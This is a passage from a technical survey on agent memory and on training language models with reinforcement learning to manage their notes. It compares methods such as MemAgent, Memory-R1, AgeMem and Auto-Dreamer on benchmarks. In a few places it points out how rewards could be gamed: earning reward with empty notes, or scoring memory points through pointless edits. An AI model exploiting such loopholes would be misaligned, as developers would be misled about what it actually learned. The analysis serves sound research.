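The wiki could also lose details when the instructions were poor. In a simulated acquisition, several agents wrote contract terms into one shared table and overwrote one another's entries, and the resulting legal brief covered only 41 of 57 required facts (72%). Anthropic then had Claude study the failures, revise the instructions, and rebuild the wiki, in a cycle much like GEPA's. Coverage rose after the revised instructions gave each contract its own page, written by a single agent, with the terms quoted word for word. Like ACE, this approach kept entries separate instead of merging them into a shared summary.

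### Do agents need a special memory system at all?

In August 2025 Letta tried a much simpler arrangement on LoCoMo. It put the conversations in files and gave an agent running GPT-4o mini a few tools to search and open them. The agent answered 74.0% of the questions correctly. Mem0 had reported 68.5% for its best version, the graph variant. Letta argued that its agent did well because models have had a lot of practice with file tools, especially from coding, and because an agent can rephrase a search that finds nothing and try again. Letta's software also indexed the files by meaning, so they weren't quite plain files.

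Yuan and colleagues later supported part of this result, finding that raw conversation beat extracted facts with all three of their search methods. The product ranking is out of date because Mem0 has since redesigned its system. The result is also weak evidence about large stores, because LoCoMo conversations are so short. With the much larger Stainless files, adding an organised wiki to search helped. A developer with a few hundred pages of history can probably start with files and a good search tool, and add more components only when the agent begins to miss things.

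### Which failures remain

These methods address many of the failures in prompted memory. Incremental edits prevent most loss of detail, and result-based scores rank misleading notes lower. Dreaming can correct a note that the agent's records contradict. Most of the gains are large enough to matter, and none of these methods changes the agent's weights.

Retrieval can still fail when the right memory is stored. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent framework that had stored the right rule for every recurring puzzle in a benchmark. It picked six memory entries before it received each puzzle, and these included the right rule only 40 out of 154 times. Choosing entries based on the puzzle would fix this without training. Scores like MemRL's wouldn't fix it, because an entry's score changes only after the entry reaches the model and gets a result.

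A lesson that was never written down has no score. Dreaming can recover it if the harness kept the transcript and the model notices that the lesson is important. This requires storing far more text than the notes alone. The model still has to guess what will matter, but it does so later, with more evidence. The guess is easy for a setup step that the agent has already needed twice. But if a remark from Monday won't matter until next month, a model dreaming on Thursday night is hardly more likely to see its importance than the agent was on Monday.

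Some notes become false through events outside the agent's records. If a colleague changes the tests on Wednesday so that they seed themselves, the change won't appear in any transcript, and a dreaming pass that compares the note with past sessions will find that they agree. The agent can discover the change only by looking at the project again or by failing because of the note. An unnecessary seeding step wouldn't cause a failure, though. It would just waste a minute each time, and because the sessions would still succeed, MemRL would raise the note's score.

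All these methods also need outside feedback on whether the agent succeeded. Test suites and games provide this well, but most office work does not. ACE's losses on the financial labelling task suggest that an agent that learns from its own unchecked opinions can perform worse than one that learns nothing.

Most of what these methods learn is also tied to one setting. ACE's bullets about AppWorld and MemRL's scores for past tasks belong to one store, and an agent that moves to a different company's software starts with an empty one. It will fill the new store by following the same instructions as before, so it will be no better at judging what to write than it was at the start of the old project. A prompt from GEPA does carry over, but it helps only to the extent that the practice tasks resembled the new work.

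## How can an agent be trained to manage its memory?

Training can improve a model's judgement about notes, and the model keeps that judgement on new projects because it is stored in the weights. With reinforcement learning, the developer needs only tasks that depend on memory and a way to check the results.

### The general recipe

Most methods follow the same steps:

1. The developer gives the model memory operations that it can call, such as adding or deleting a note, in the same way that it already calls a search tool.
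2. The developer builds tasks that the model can't finish without memory, often by clearing the context window between the information and the question.
3. The model attempts each task several times from start to finish, and a program scores the final result.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that whatever the model wrote in the better attempts, including its notes, becomes more likely.

The second step takes the most care. If the answer is still in the context window, or the model knows it from its original training, the model can earn the reward with an empty notes file and learns nothing about memory. The third step limits which tasks a developer can use. Most of these methods train on questions with short, known answers because they are easy to score, and none trains on tasks comparable to a month of office work.

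### GRPO with four attempts

Most of this research uses GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, or a close variant. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task with one another. The model attempts the task $G$ times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ, and each attempt gets a reward $r_i$. The software then calculates an "advantage" for each attempt:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

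Suppose the developer of the billing agent turns its Monday and Thursday sessions into a training task. The reward is 1 if Thursday's tests pass within a limited number of steps, and 0 otherwise. Four attempts might turn out like this:

| Attempt | Notes written on Monday | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seed the database before the tests; the owner is on a train | 1 | +1.5 |
| 2 | The owner is on a train | 0 | −0.5 |
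| 3 | The tests are unreliable | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | None | 0 | −0.5 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the successful attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.5 = 1.5. Training then looks for weights that increase

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \rho_i A_i - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of attempt $i$ under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. Before the update, every $\rho_i$ is 1 and the advantages add up to 0. If a small change to the weights makes the first attempt 10% more likely and each of the others 2% less likely, the sum rises to (1.1 × 1.5 − 3 × 0.98 × 0.5)/4, or 0.045, so training moves the weights in that direction. The last term penalizes drifting too far from a reference copy of the model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Many versions also limit how much a single update can gain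 from changing $\rho_i$.

If all four attempts at a task succeed, or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. Training therefore needs tasks that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

### Why one reward is weak evidence about one note

The first attempt produced two notes, and GRPO gives each an advantage of +1.5. The note about the train also appears in the second attempt, where it gets −0.5. On balance, the update makes the model more likely to write down that the owner is on a train, although that note had nothing to do with the result.

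As in the training by Huo and colleagues, such mistakes should average out over many attempts, but more attempts are needed when each contains thirty notes instead of two. Bad luck can also give a good note a negative advantage, if the agent never opens it on Thursday, or opens it and then breaks the discount field for an unrelated reason.

Running more attempts is the simplest remedy. Developers can also shorten the stretch between a note and its reward, or reward the notes separately.

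### MemAgent and the one-page memory

The simplest kind of memory to train is a single short text that the model rewrites as it reads. In *MemAgent*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, to read long documents this way. The software cuts a document into chunks of 5,000 tokens. At each step the model is given the question, the next chunk and its current memory of at most 1,024 tokens, and it writes a new memory that replaces the old one. After the last chunk, it answers from the question and the memory alone. The context window never holds more than about 8,000 tokens, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the document.

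The training questions came from HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from two Wikipedia articles. The researchers removed the questions that the models could answer without reading anything, about half of the total, which left enough for 32,768 training examples. They then mixed the relevant articles with unrelated ones to make documents of about 200 articles, or some 28,000 tokens. A second stage added harder questions on documents of up to 60,000 tokens. The reward was 1 if the final answer matched the known one and 0 otherwise. The training method was a variant of GRPO with 16 attempts in each group, and every memory update in an attempt got the same credit as its final answer.

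This is plain outcome reward, and it worked partly because the training tasks were short. A document of 28,000 tokens takes about six memory updates, so training has to assign credit for the outcome across only those few updates.

The table shows the percentage of HotpotQA questions answered correctly at different document lengths. The search baseline gives the same model the eight articles most similar to the question.

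| 14B model | 7,000 tokens | 112,000 | 896,000 | 3.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document placed in the window | 75.0 | 44.5 | 2.3 | not tested |
| Search, best eight articles | 78.1 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 64.8 |
| Trained memory | 80.5 | 81.3 | 75.8 | 71.1 |

The model with the document placed in its window can read only about 120,000 tokens, so it never sees most of an 896,000-token document. Ordinary search is a better baseline, and the gap there is much smaller. Each test seems to have had 128 questions, so one question is worth 0.8 points and some of the smaller gaps could be chance.

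To isolate the effect of training, Yu and colleagues ran the same procedure with untrained models. Each model had to find one planted fact, such as a number, in a document of 512,000 tokens. Training raised the 14B model's average score across three levels of difficulty from 40.1% to 98.2%, and the 7B model's from 88.5% to 96.6%. An untrained 32B model scored 71.9%, below the untrained 7B model, so a larger model didn't reliably keep better notes. The prompts and the memory limit were the same throughout, so the gains come from the change in weights.

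Training also taught the models to keep old information. In one test, the researchers put one necessary fact at the start of the document and the other at the end. With 448,000 tokens between them, the first fact had to survive about 90 rewrites, yet the 14B model did slightly better than when the facts were in random places. Shen and Li's trained writer showed no clear gain when a fact had to last through many rewrites. One likely reason for the difference is that MemAgent's model sees the question at every step, so it knows what to look for, which isn't possible for an agent taking notes for a later, unknown task.

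Even when the model has the question, the order of the facts can make it lose information it needs. One question was about the younger brother of a guest star in a cartoon episode. The model first read that the actor Brian Doyle-Murray is Bill Murray's older brother and left this out as irrelevant. It did not learn that Doyle-Murray was the guest star until 72 chunks later. In another case, the model had filled its memory with the headquarters of unrelated companies, including a pizza chain and a tour operator. When the right company finally appeared, the model added it at the end, and the length limit cut the entry off before the name of the city.

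### Training through compaction

When a long task fills a coding agent's context window, the harness resorts to compaction, in which the model writes a summary and continues from it. A developer can include compaction in reinforcement learning by giving the model tasks too long for one window. If the tests pass at the end, training reinforces the summaries along with the code changes.

Some developers of commercial models have adopted this approach. OpenAI described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, as its first model natively trained to work across multiple context windows through compaction, but it didn't describe the reward it used. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has said it trained its Composer 1.5 model to summarise its own work whenever it ran out of context during reinforcement learning, sometimes several times in one hard task.

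Such a model's summaries are no longer purely prompted, even if the harness still prompts for them. They are also easier to write than notes carried between sessions, because the task is already under way and the summaries only have to last until it ends.

### Memory-R1 and the two dogs

Rewriting one page won't work for a store with hundreds of notes, where the model has to decide what to do with each new fact. *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the 2025 design of Mem0 and trains its memory manager, the model that chooses whether to add, update or delete a note, or do nothing.

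One of their examples comes from a LoCoMo conversation in which Andrew has adopted a dog called Buddy. The store has one note about the adoption and another about Andrew's walks with Buddy. Later, Andrew tells a friend that his new puppy is called Scout. The untrained manager treated the two names as a contradiction, so it deleted both notes about Buddy and added one about Scout. The trained manager updated the adoption note to say that Andrew had adopted Buddy and later a second dog, Scout.

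Both managers had the same instructions, which define each operation and give examples. One instruction is to delete a memory when a new fact contradicts it, and the untrained manager applied it too readily. Rewarding correct answers discourages this. If a training question asks how many dogs someone has and the answer is two, attempts that delete the memory of the first dog lead to the answer "one" and get no reward, while attempts that keep both memories can be rewarded.

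The researchers used only one of LoCoMo's ten conversations, with 152 questions, for training. They used a second for validation and the other eight, with 1,307 questions, for testing. For each training example, they built a store from the previous 50 turns of conversation and gave the manager a new turn with the questions linked to it. A separate model then answered the questions using the updated store, and the manager received a reward only if the answer exactly matched the known one.

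This setup makes credit assignment much easier than in a long session, because the attempts in a GRPO group begin with the same fact and store and differ only in how the manager handles that fact. The researchers also kept the answering model fixed while they trained the manager, so an improvement in the answers couldn't come from changes to that model. But the manager gets no credit for an edit that helps only after many more edits.

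In a separate step, the answering model was trained to pick out the useful entries from 60 retrieved memories before answering. The table shows the share of test answers that a language-model judge accepted, with Llama 3.1 8B in both roles.

| Trained parts | Answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 47.8 |
| Answering model only | 52.9 |
| Manager only | 59.9 |
| Both | 62.7 |

The manager accounts for most of the gain. Mem0 scored 45.7% with the same model. The judge had instructions to be "generous", so the absolute scores are probably a little high, but the same judge graded every system.

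The training conversation and the test conversations come from the same small synthetic collection, so the results are weak evidence about other kinds of memory. It also isn't clear that the manager learned from outcomes alone. According to the main text, the answer reward makes labels unnecessary, but an appendix describes labelling the correct operation for each training turn.

The trained manager's notes aren't always good, either. In another example, Joanna mentions being allergic to turtles and cockroaches. The untrained manager deleted the note that Joanna finds turtles peaceful, while the trained one sensibly kept it. But the trained manager also wrote a note that lists cockroaches among the reptiles and mentions the same allergies twice. Since the reward depends only on answers, a clumsy or false note can lower it only if a question depends on that note.

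### AgeMem and its three stages

Memory-R1's manager only maintains the store, and another model does the task. AgeMem, the system from Du's survey that learned to summarise its results before its context window filled up, trains one agent to do both. In *Agentic Memory*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave the agent six memory tools. Three of them add, update and delete notes in a lasting store. The others retrieve notes into the context window, summarise parts of the window, and filter out irrelevant messages.

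Each training task has three stages:

1. The agent has a casual conversation that contains some facts, and it can save what it likes. It doesn't yet know what the question will be.
2. The harness clears the context window but keeps the store. The agent then receives messages that are related to the topic but irrelevant or misleading, and it can filter or summarise them.
3. The agent receives the question and has to answer it with the help of its stored notes.

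This task is much closer to the billing agent's problem than MemAgent's is. The agent has to guess what will be useful, and it loses any fact it didn't save when the window is cleared. The questions again come from HotpotQA, whose list of supporting facts for each question provides the material for the first conversation.

The reward adds three scores, each with a weight of 1. For the task score, a language model grades the answer from 0 to 1, or gives −1 if there is no answer. The context score measures how efficiently the agent used its context window. The memory score combines the share of saved notes that a language model rates as valuable, whether the agent updated or deleted any note, and how relevant the retrieved notes were. The model that rates the saved notes is given the question and the correct answer, so it rates them with hindsight. The agent loses points if it takes too many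 turns or overflows its window.

The software for Yu and colleagues' training method, "step-wise GRPO", calculates one advantage for the whole attempt and copies it to every step. A useless note in a successful attempt therefore gets the same credit as a useful one, although they present the method as a way to connect the final reward to particular memory decisions. The memory score does lower the reward for an attempt with many worthless notes, but it also applies to the attempt as a whole.

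The weights can also rank a wrong answer above a correct one. A correct answer (1.0) with weak context and memory scores (0.3 and 0.2) gets 1.5 in total, while a wrong answer (0) with strong ones (0.9 and 0.8) gets 1.7. An agent can get the part of the memory score for updating or deleting a note as easily with a pointless edit as with a useful one.

The researchers tested AgeMem on HotpotQA and four benchmarks involving household tasks, science experiments, planning problems and a grid world. The table shows the average scores.

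| | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 28.1 | 44.0 |
| Mem0 | 37.1 | 44.7 |
| A-MEM | 36.8 | 45.7 |
| AgeMem before training | 33.4 | 45.6 |
| AgeMem after training | 42.0 | 54.3 |

With the 7B model, the untrained agent did worse than Mem0 and A-MEM even though it had more tools, but after training it did better than both. On HotpotQA, training also raised the number of notes it saved per task from 0.9 to 1.6 and led it to update and delete notes, which it had almost never done before.

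On HotpotQA, the 7B agent scored 45.4 before training. Training on the task score alone raised this to 50.9, and adding the other scores raised it to 54.4, so more than half of the gain came from the task score.

### Rewards for single memory steps

Two other methods give individual memory steps their own reward. *Mem-α* (Wang, Takanobu and colleagues, 2025) trains Qwen3 4B to maintain a store with three parts: a short summary that is always in view, a list of facts, and a list of dated events. After the model has read a whole history, a fixed larger model answers questions from the store using a fixed search tool. The reward for every memory step includes the share of correct answers and a bonus for keeping the store small. Each step is also scored separately on whether its tool calls ran without errors and whether a language model judged its changes valid.

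The validity score mattered a great deal. The model averaged 0.389 on the validation tasks before training, 0.642 after full training, and 0.543 when trained without the validity score. But the score measures only whether a note is properly formed and in the right place, so a tidy note about the owner's train would presumably pass even if it wasn't worth keeping.

The researchers trained the model on histories of at most 30,000 tokens and tested it on histories of more than 400,000. On the longest test, with 474,000 tokens, it scored 0.68, compared with 0.45 for a simple search over the original text. Its store for that test held 323,000 tokens, about two thirds of the length of the history. On the shorter validation tasks, training increased the average size of the store from 3,900 to 7,900 tokens, so much of what the model learned may have been to write more down. When the researchers strengthened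 the bonus for a small store, the store shrank to 3,600 tokens and the score fell to 0.509.

Wang and colleagues did not train the agent to correct notes that new information contradicts, because they found no realistic tests for this skill. Their work therefore doesn't show whether training helps with outdated notes, a problem on which prompted memory can do worse than no memory.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPO*, measure directly how useful each memory is. Their agent answers questions with several parts by searching Wikipedia or the web. At each step it rewrites a summary of what it has found, then reasons and searches again, and the next step sees only the question and the latest step. For each summary, the software calculates how likely the model would be to produce the correct answer:

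$$R^M = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, summary}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, history so far})$$

Suppose the model would give the correct answer with probability 0.5 after reading the full history. A summary that keeps the key facts and drops the clutter might raise this to 0.6, for a reward of +0.1. A summary that loses a key fact might lower it to 0.1, for a reward of −0.4. The software compares these rewards across all the summaries in a group of attempts and adds the result to the usual advantage, but only for the words in the summary.

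This would probably have helped with MemAgent's cartoon question. A summary that mentions Bill Murray makes the answer "Bill Murray" more likely, even before the agent knows who the guest star was, so the agent would get credit for saving the fact right away. But the calculation needs a known answer, and it works best when the answer is short. It would be hard to apply to the billing agent, because a discount field has no single correct text.

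Li and colleagues trained on questions with one or two parts and tested on questions with up to ten. Their 7B model averaged 37.6 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answers. The same base model trained with GRPO but without a summary averaged 30.5 and used more than three times as many tokens. This comparison shows that trained summaries help, but it doesn't test the separate reward. To test that, they trained another model that wrote summaries but received only the outcome reward, and it did worse. On ten-part questions, its summaries also became less informative over the first ten steps, while the full method's summaries became more informative.

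### Training the clean-up between sessions

All of these methods train the agent to manage memory while it works. Dreaming happens afterwards, and developers have mostly relied on prompts for it. LightMem, for example, writes notes during use and periodically consolidates them through a fixed series of prompted steps, in which the model decides what to do with one entry at a time. An old entry stays unless the model changes or deletes it.

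Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Dreamer*, trained a model to consolidate an agent's notes. After each session, a fixed, prompted writer adds notes without looking at the existing ones. Every few sessions, the trained model, which started as Qwen3 14B, takes the new notes and any older ones that the agent used during those sessions. It can search the store and reread the original session records behind these notes. It then writes a new set of notes, and the software replaces the whole old group with them. By default, a note is dropped from the active store unless the model writes it again, so duplicates don't have to be deleted one by one.

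The reward comes from the agent's results on other tasks. During training, the agent receives only the new notes, so the rest of the store can't earn credit for them. The software also hides some of the new notes at random, runs the tasks again, and adds a bonus for the difference:

$$r = U(S) + \alpha\,\big(U(S) - \mathbb{E}[U(\tilde S)]\big)$$

Here $U(S)$ is the agent's average result with the full new set of notes, $\tilde S$ is the set with some notes hidden, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bonus. If the agent succeeds on 60% of tasks with all the notes and on 45% with some of them hidden, the difference is 0.15. If half the notes are duplicates, hiding some changes little and the bonus is close to zero. If some are harmful, the agent may do better without them, which makes the bonus negative. The bonus goes to the set as a whole, so it rewards having few wasted notes but doesn't identify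 which ones are wasted. Training also takes more compute, since every set of notes needs additional runs.

On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, the agent succeeded on 41.1% of tasks with Auto-Dreamer, seven points more than with the best competing memory system, and Auto-Dreamer's memory store was one-twelfth the size. Auto-Dreamer was trained only on ScienceWorld sessions, but it also outperformed the competing systems on household and web tasks.

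Rereading the original sessions partly protects the model against the slow loss of detail that Zhang and colleagues saw when a model kept rewriting its own lessons. But the model finds a session through the notes that link to it, so if the prompted writer recorded nothing about Monday's search for the missing customers, the model has no link to that session.

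## Does training beat a good prompt, and does it transfer?

The fair comparison for a trained model is the same model with the best available prompt. Engram ran a test very close to this in November 2026. The company kept the notes, the harness and a GEPA-optimised system prompt fixed, then trained the model to answer questions with them. Accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

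Engram used three workspaces, meaning bodies of material that an agent has to search to do its work.

| Workspace | Contents | Typical task | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey C&H | A synthetic law firm's emails, memos, legal documents and spreadsheets, about 100 million tokens | Find the antitrust matters that received clearance, with the documents that prove it | Qwen 3.8 27B |
| Hex Shorelane Commerce | The data warehouse of a synthetic office-supplies business, with inconsistent identifiers and definitions | Decide whether to approve more spending on advertising | GLM-5.3-Flash |
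| Engram Internal | An October 2026 copy of the company's own shared documents | Trace how a team's goals changed over its daily meetings | Qwen 3.8 27B |

The test questions were different from the training questions. The law-firm test had only 125 questions, so a seven-point gain there would be about nine questions. A 20-point gain would be hard to explain by chance.

Training cost between 5% and 30% as much as building the notes. Engram calculates that training pays for itself within days, because the trained model is cheaper to run than a frontier model of similar accuracy. The actual time depends on how many questions the workspace gets. If training costs $2,000 and saves 20 cents per question, it pays for itself after 10,000 questions, which a large company might ask in a week and a small one in several years.

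A model that needed retraining every time its notes changed would be much less useful. Engram's trained model kept its lead over the untrained one after 23 million tokens of edits. The edited notes still described the same workspace, though, so this is an easier test than moving the model to another company.

A separate agent, running on Claude Sonnet and Haiku, writes all the notes, so the experiment shows only what training adds to reading. It leaves out writing, which is hard because feedback is delayed. Engram also has a commercial interest in the result. According to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*, the company trains models on its customers' information, and Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* describes the Engram founders' aim of putting a team's knowledge into a model's weights.

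### Training the model that writes

In *AUTOMEM*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison for an agent that writes its own notes. The agent, Qwen2.5 32B, keeps files while playing three long computer games: Crafter, where it has to survive and make tools; MiniHack, a set of short puzzles and quests; and NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people years to master.

The researchers improved the agent in two stages. First, Claude Opus 4.6 read complete game records, looked for memory failures, and rewrote the prompts, the file layout and the surrounding code. In NetHack, for example, the agent had filled its map file with thousands of duplicate entries, so Claude introduced a map with one entry per location. The researchers kept a revision only if the agent then did better on the same fixed games. Second, they trained a copy of the model on its own best memory decisions, which Claude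 Opus 4.7 had picked out. This copy handled the files, and the original model chose the moves.

| Average progress through the game (%) | Crafter | MiniHack | NetHack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompts and files | 25.0 | 7.5 | 0.42 |
| After rewriting prompts, files and code | 47.3 | 27.5 | 1.57 |
| After training as well | 51.4 | 30.0 | 1.85 |

Rewriting added about 20 points in Crafter and in MiniHack, and training added four or fewer. The MiniHack score comes from 40 games, so the gain from training is one extra game. The Crafter gain is less than one of the game's 22 achievements, averaged over ten games. The NetHack scores come from five games. All three gains are within the margin of error.

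In NetHack, training made the model search its files much more often before adding to them, from one search per 4.7 writes to one per 1.3. The prompts already encouraged this habit. It's less clear that searching more helped the model win games.

Some of the gain from rewriting came from changes other than better memory. Claude gave the NetHack agent a strategy guide with instructions to find the stairs and go down, and added code that kept the inventory file up to date. The files start empty in every game, so the experiment doesn't test whether a note helps in a later session.

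Memory-R1, Mem-α and AgeMem reported larger gains from training the writer than Wu, Zhu and colleagues did. But they measured those gains against their developers' own instructions, while Wu, Zhu and colleagues started from instructions that a strong model had already improved several times. A better prompt may therefore achieve much of the improvement that training makes over a first prompt.

### A general harness against specialised memory

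A memory system can also do well on one kind of work and badly on others. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, compared eight memory designs on five families of tasks: conversations, large document collections, questions about an agent's past sessions, memory stress tests, and live tasks such as household chores and shopping. One design puts the whole history in the prompt. Two others use reinforcement learning, Mem-T to train a policy for managing memory and MemRL to learn scores for its notes.

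They also tested DCI-Lite, a plain agent harness built for search. It stores the raw text and gives the model two tools, one to search for words and patterns and one to open the results. The table shows some of the scores, mostly with Qwen3 32B. The last column is each system's average rank across all the benchmarks, so lower is better.

| | Conversations (LoCoMo) | Documents (HotpotQA) | Past household sessions | Past database sessions | Average rank |
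|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCI-Lite | 45.0 | 87.5 | 32.2 | 25.5 | 3.67 |
| Whole history in the prompt | 61.5 | 58.0 | 26.9 | 35.4 | 4.00 |
| HippoRAG (a graph of facts) | 58.0 | 83.5 | 10.9 | 23.0 | 4.17 |
| LightMem | 62.0 | 78.5 | 9.4 | 15.6 | 5.11 |
| Mem-T | 66.5 | 63.5 | 26.0 | 10.0 | 6.06 |
| MemRL | 47.5 | 62.0 | 5.4 | 18.8 | 7.33 |

DCI-Lite had the best average rank, but it only narrowly beat putting everything in the prompt and did worst on LoCoMo. Mem-T did best on LoCoMo and worst on the database sessions.

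Chen and colleagues think DCI-Lite is the most general because it selects what matters only after it receives the question. The other systems organise the history in advance and can lose what a later question needs. HippoRAG, for instance, stores facts about people and things, so it can't answer a question about which step of a web session came after a given number of scrolls. In a check of 60 questions, its store contained the answers to only 10%. PlugMem, another system in the study, keeps the raw record, and its store contained 98% of the answers. But its fixed search returned a short note that often lacked the necessary detail, and the model couldn't search again. PlugMem scored between 17% and 25% on questions about past sessions.

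Organising information in advance helps when an answer has to be pieced together from many places. About 61% of LoCoMo questions need this, compared with 18% of HotpotQA questions and around 10% of those about household and database sessions. Chen and colleagues therefore built AutoMEM (unrelated to the system of Wu, Zhu and colleagues), which adds a ready-made index to the tools of a plain harness. A second model call checks whether the agent has found enough evidence and, if not, points out what is missing. AutoMEM had the best average rank of all the systems, at 3.10. Without any training, it scored 67.3 on LoCoMo, about the same as Mem-T. Its designers had already seen the results on these benchmarks, which gives it some advantage.

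The study is good evidence that two existing trained systems, Mem-T and MemRL, are narrow. It is weaker evidence about training in general, because both systems also differ from DCI-Lite in what they store and how they search. Nobody trained a model to use DCI-Lite and then tested it on all five families.

The same study compares training and notes more directly on ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks. Qwen2.5 7B succeeded on 46.7% of tasks without memory, and no memory system improved on that. The researchers then wrote an ideal set of notes by hand, using the rules that experts follow to win, and put it in the system prompt, which raised success to 71.7%. The model reached 86.7% when it was trained on the tasks with GRPO and given no notes.

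The handwritten rules stopped the model from wandering until it ran out of steps, but 17 of its 32 failures remained. In those, the right action depended on details such as which cupboards were open, and a short list of rules can't cover every case. The model also sometimes followed an irrelevant rule because its wording resembled the task. Better notes can't easily fix these problems. However, the training in this experiment taught the model to do household tasks, and it would have to be repeated for other kinds of work.

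### How the training data shapes what a model learns

Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviors that help on the training tasks. If those tasks never contain an outdated fact, for example, training won't reward the model for checking dates.

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents*, tried to measure this by changing only the training questions. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5 7B to answer questions from a memory store built by fixed rules. One copy trained on 152 questions from LoCoMo, one on 60 from LongMemEval, and one on both sets. Scores range from 0 to 1 and measure how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer.

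On LongMemEval, the untrained model scored 0.141. Training on a different benchmark, LoCoMo, raised this to 0.147, training on LongMemEval itself to 0.151, and training on both to 0.155, but these differences are tiny.

The LoCoMo results contradict one another, so it is unclear whether mixed training helped there. Mixed training has the highest overall score, 0.131. But averaging the scores for each question type, weighted by the number of questions, gives 0.131 for training on LoCoMo alone and 0.120 for mixed training, slightly below the untrained model's 0.123. He, Lin and colleagues conclude that mixing mainly affects which types of question improve. That is plausible, but many of the differences between types are a few thousandths, and they accept that individual differences may not be reliable.

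The experiment also shows how easily memory training can fail. At first the reward required an exact match with the correct answer, and each GRPO group had only four attempts. For several hundred steps, all four attempts failed every time, so the model learned nothing about the task. It began to learn when the researchers gave partial credit for overlapping words.

Li, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue in *MemTrain* that trained skills are narrow because developers train on only a few kinds of question. They do so because reinforcement learning needs questions with known answers, which are expensive to collect for long tasks. *Just-In-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* (2026) describes a similar problem and generates artificial questions of many types. Li, Xing and colleagues didn't test their explanation directly, but they found a way to train memory without any questions.

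Their software joins 150 Wikipedia passages into a document of 24,000 to 40,000 tokens and hides one name or number everywhere it appears. The model reads the document in chunks with a short memory, as MemAgent does, and then has to work out what is hidden. The software also takes the memory from some point along the way, hides a different detail in an earlier chunk, and asks the model to restore it. The reward combines the two tests:

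$$R = \text{final answer correct (1 or 0)} + \lambda \cdot \text{share of recall attempts correct}$$

With $\lambda$ set to 0.5, a model that gets the final answer and half of its recall attempts right receives 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. The recall test is needed because a model could reach the final answer with a memory that has lost everything else. Removing the test lowered the smaller model's average score on long documents from 70.3 to 63.3.

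The researchers then trained each model on a particular task in the usual way, with or without this practice beforehand.

| | Qwen3 4B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Long documents, task training only | 65.1 | 55.9 |
| Long documents, practice and then task training | 70.3 | 73.5 |
| Questions with a search tool, no training | 20.6 | 11.2 |
| Questions with a search tool, task training only | 21.5 | 23.9 |
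| Questions with a search tool, practice and then task training | 32.1 | 32.4 |

The practice didn't involve a search tool, so the last three rows show some transfer. Task training alone raised the 4B model's score by less than one point, and practice beforehand added another 10.6. Even with 300 extra steps of training on the long documents, the best result without practice was still 2.6 points behind.

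One example suggests that the extra practice taught the model to keep facts that might matter later. The question was where the director of the film *Big Stone Gap* was based. According to the first chunk, Adriana Trigiani, a film director, lived in Greenwich Village, and according to the next, she had directed the film. By then the model with task training alone had dropped her address, while the model with the extra practice had kept it, along with a note that nothing yet linked her to the film. MemAgent got the Bill Murray question wrong because it also dropped a fact it later needed.

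All of this practice text came from Wikipedia, as did HotpotQA, one of the main tests. The results show that general practice helps with other questions about encyclopedia articles, but not that it would help an agent keep notes on billing software.

For now, some developers accept narrow skills and train again for each kind of work. *MemComposer* (2026) trains a small model to assemble memories for customer-service agents, with separate training for shops, airlines and telecoms. Training a 4B model on six or eight GPUs took 24 GPU-hours for shops, 16 for airlines and 82 for telecoms, and simulating customers took up most of each run. That is little enough to make a specialist for each field practical, as long as someone can build the simulator.

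### How fair are the published comparisons?

The gain from training depends a good deal on how the untrained model was prompted. Two studies tested Qwen2.5 7B on ALFWorld. In *MemHarness* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the model succeeded on 14.5% of tasks with no special prompting and 27.9% with a prompt that had it reason before each action. Chen and colleagues tuned their prompts to the task, and the same model reached 46.7%.

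| Untrained starting point | Success before training | After GRPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model (MemHarness study) | 14.5 | 76.4 | 61.9 |
| Model that reasons before acting (MemHarness study) | 27.9 | 76.4 | 48.5 |
| Tuned prompt (cross-scenario study) | 46.7 | 86.7 | 40.0 |
| Tuned prompt and expert notes (cross-scenario study) | 71.7 | 86.7 | 15.0 |

The two studies calculate their averages differently, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but the apparent benefit of training ranges from 15 to 62 points depending on the starting point.

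Weak memory baselines cause a similar problem. MemHarness trains a model to rewrite each retrieved memory to fit the current situation before acting on it. It reached 85.2% on ALFWorld, 33 points more than a model trained with Mem0 attached. But Mem0 was built to remember facts from conversations, and the model trained with it scored much lower than one trained without memory (52.0% against 76.4%). The model trained without memory is a fairer baseline. MemHarness beat it by 8.8 points, still a substantial gain, by learning to adapt memories before using them.

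Developers also rarely run rival systems exactly as their makers intended. Jiang and colleagues say they used adapted versions of other memory systems in a shared harness. This keeps the rest of the setup equal, but it may leave out parts a system needs to work well.

Many training sets are also close to the tests, as Memory-R1's was. *Memory-R2* (2026) trained on two LoCoMo conversations, with 328 questions in total, and tested on seven others. The same procedure generated all nine conversations, so a model could learn which topics LoCoMo questions tend to cover and save that information. This is a reasonable way to show that training works at all, but someone whose agent does different work can't expect the same gain.

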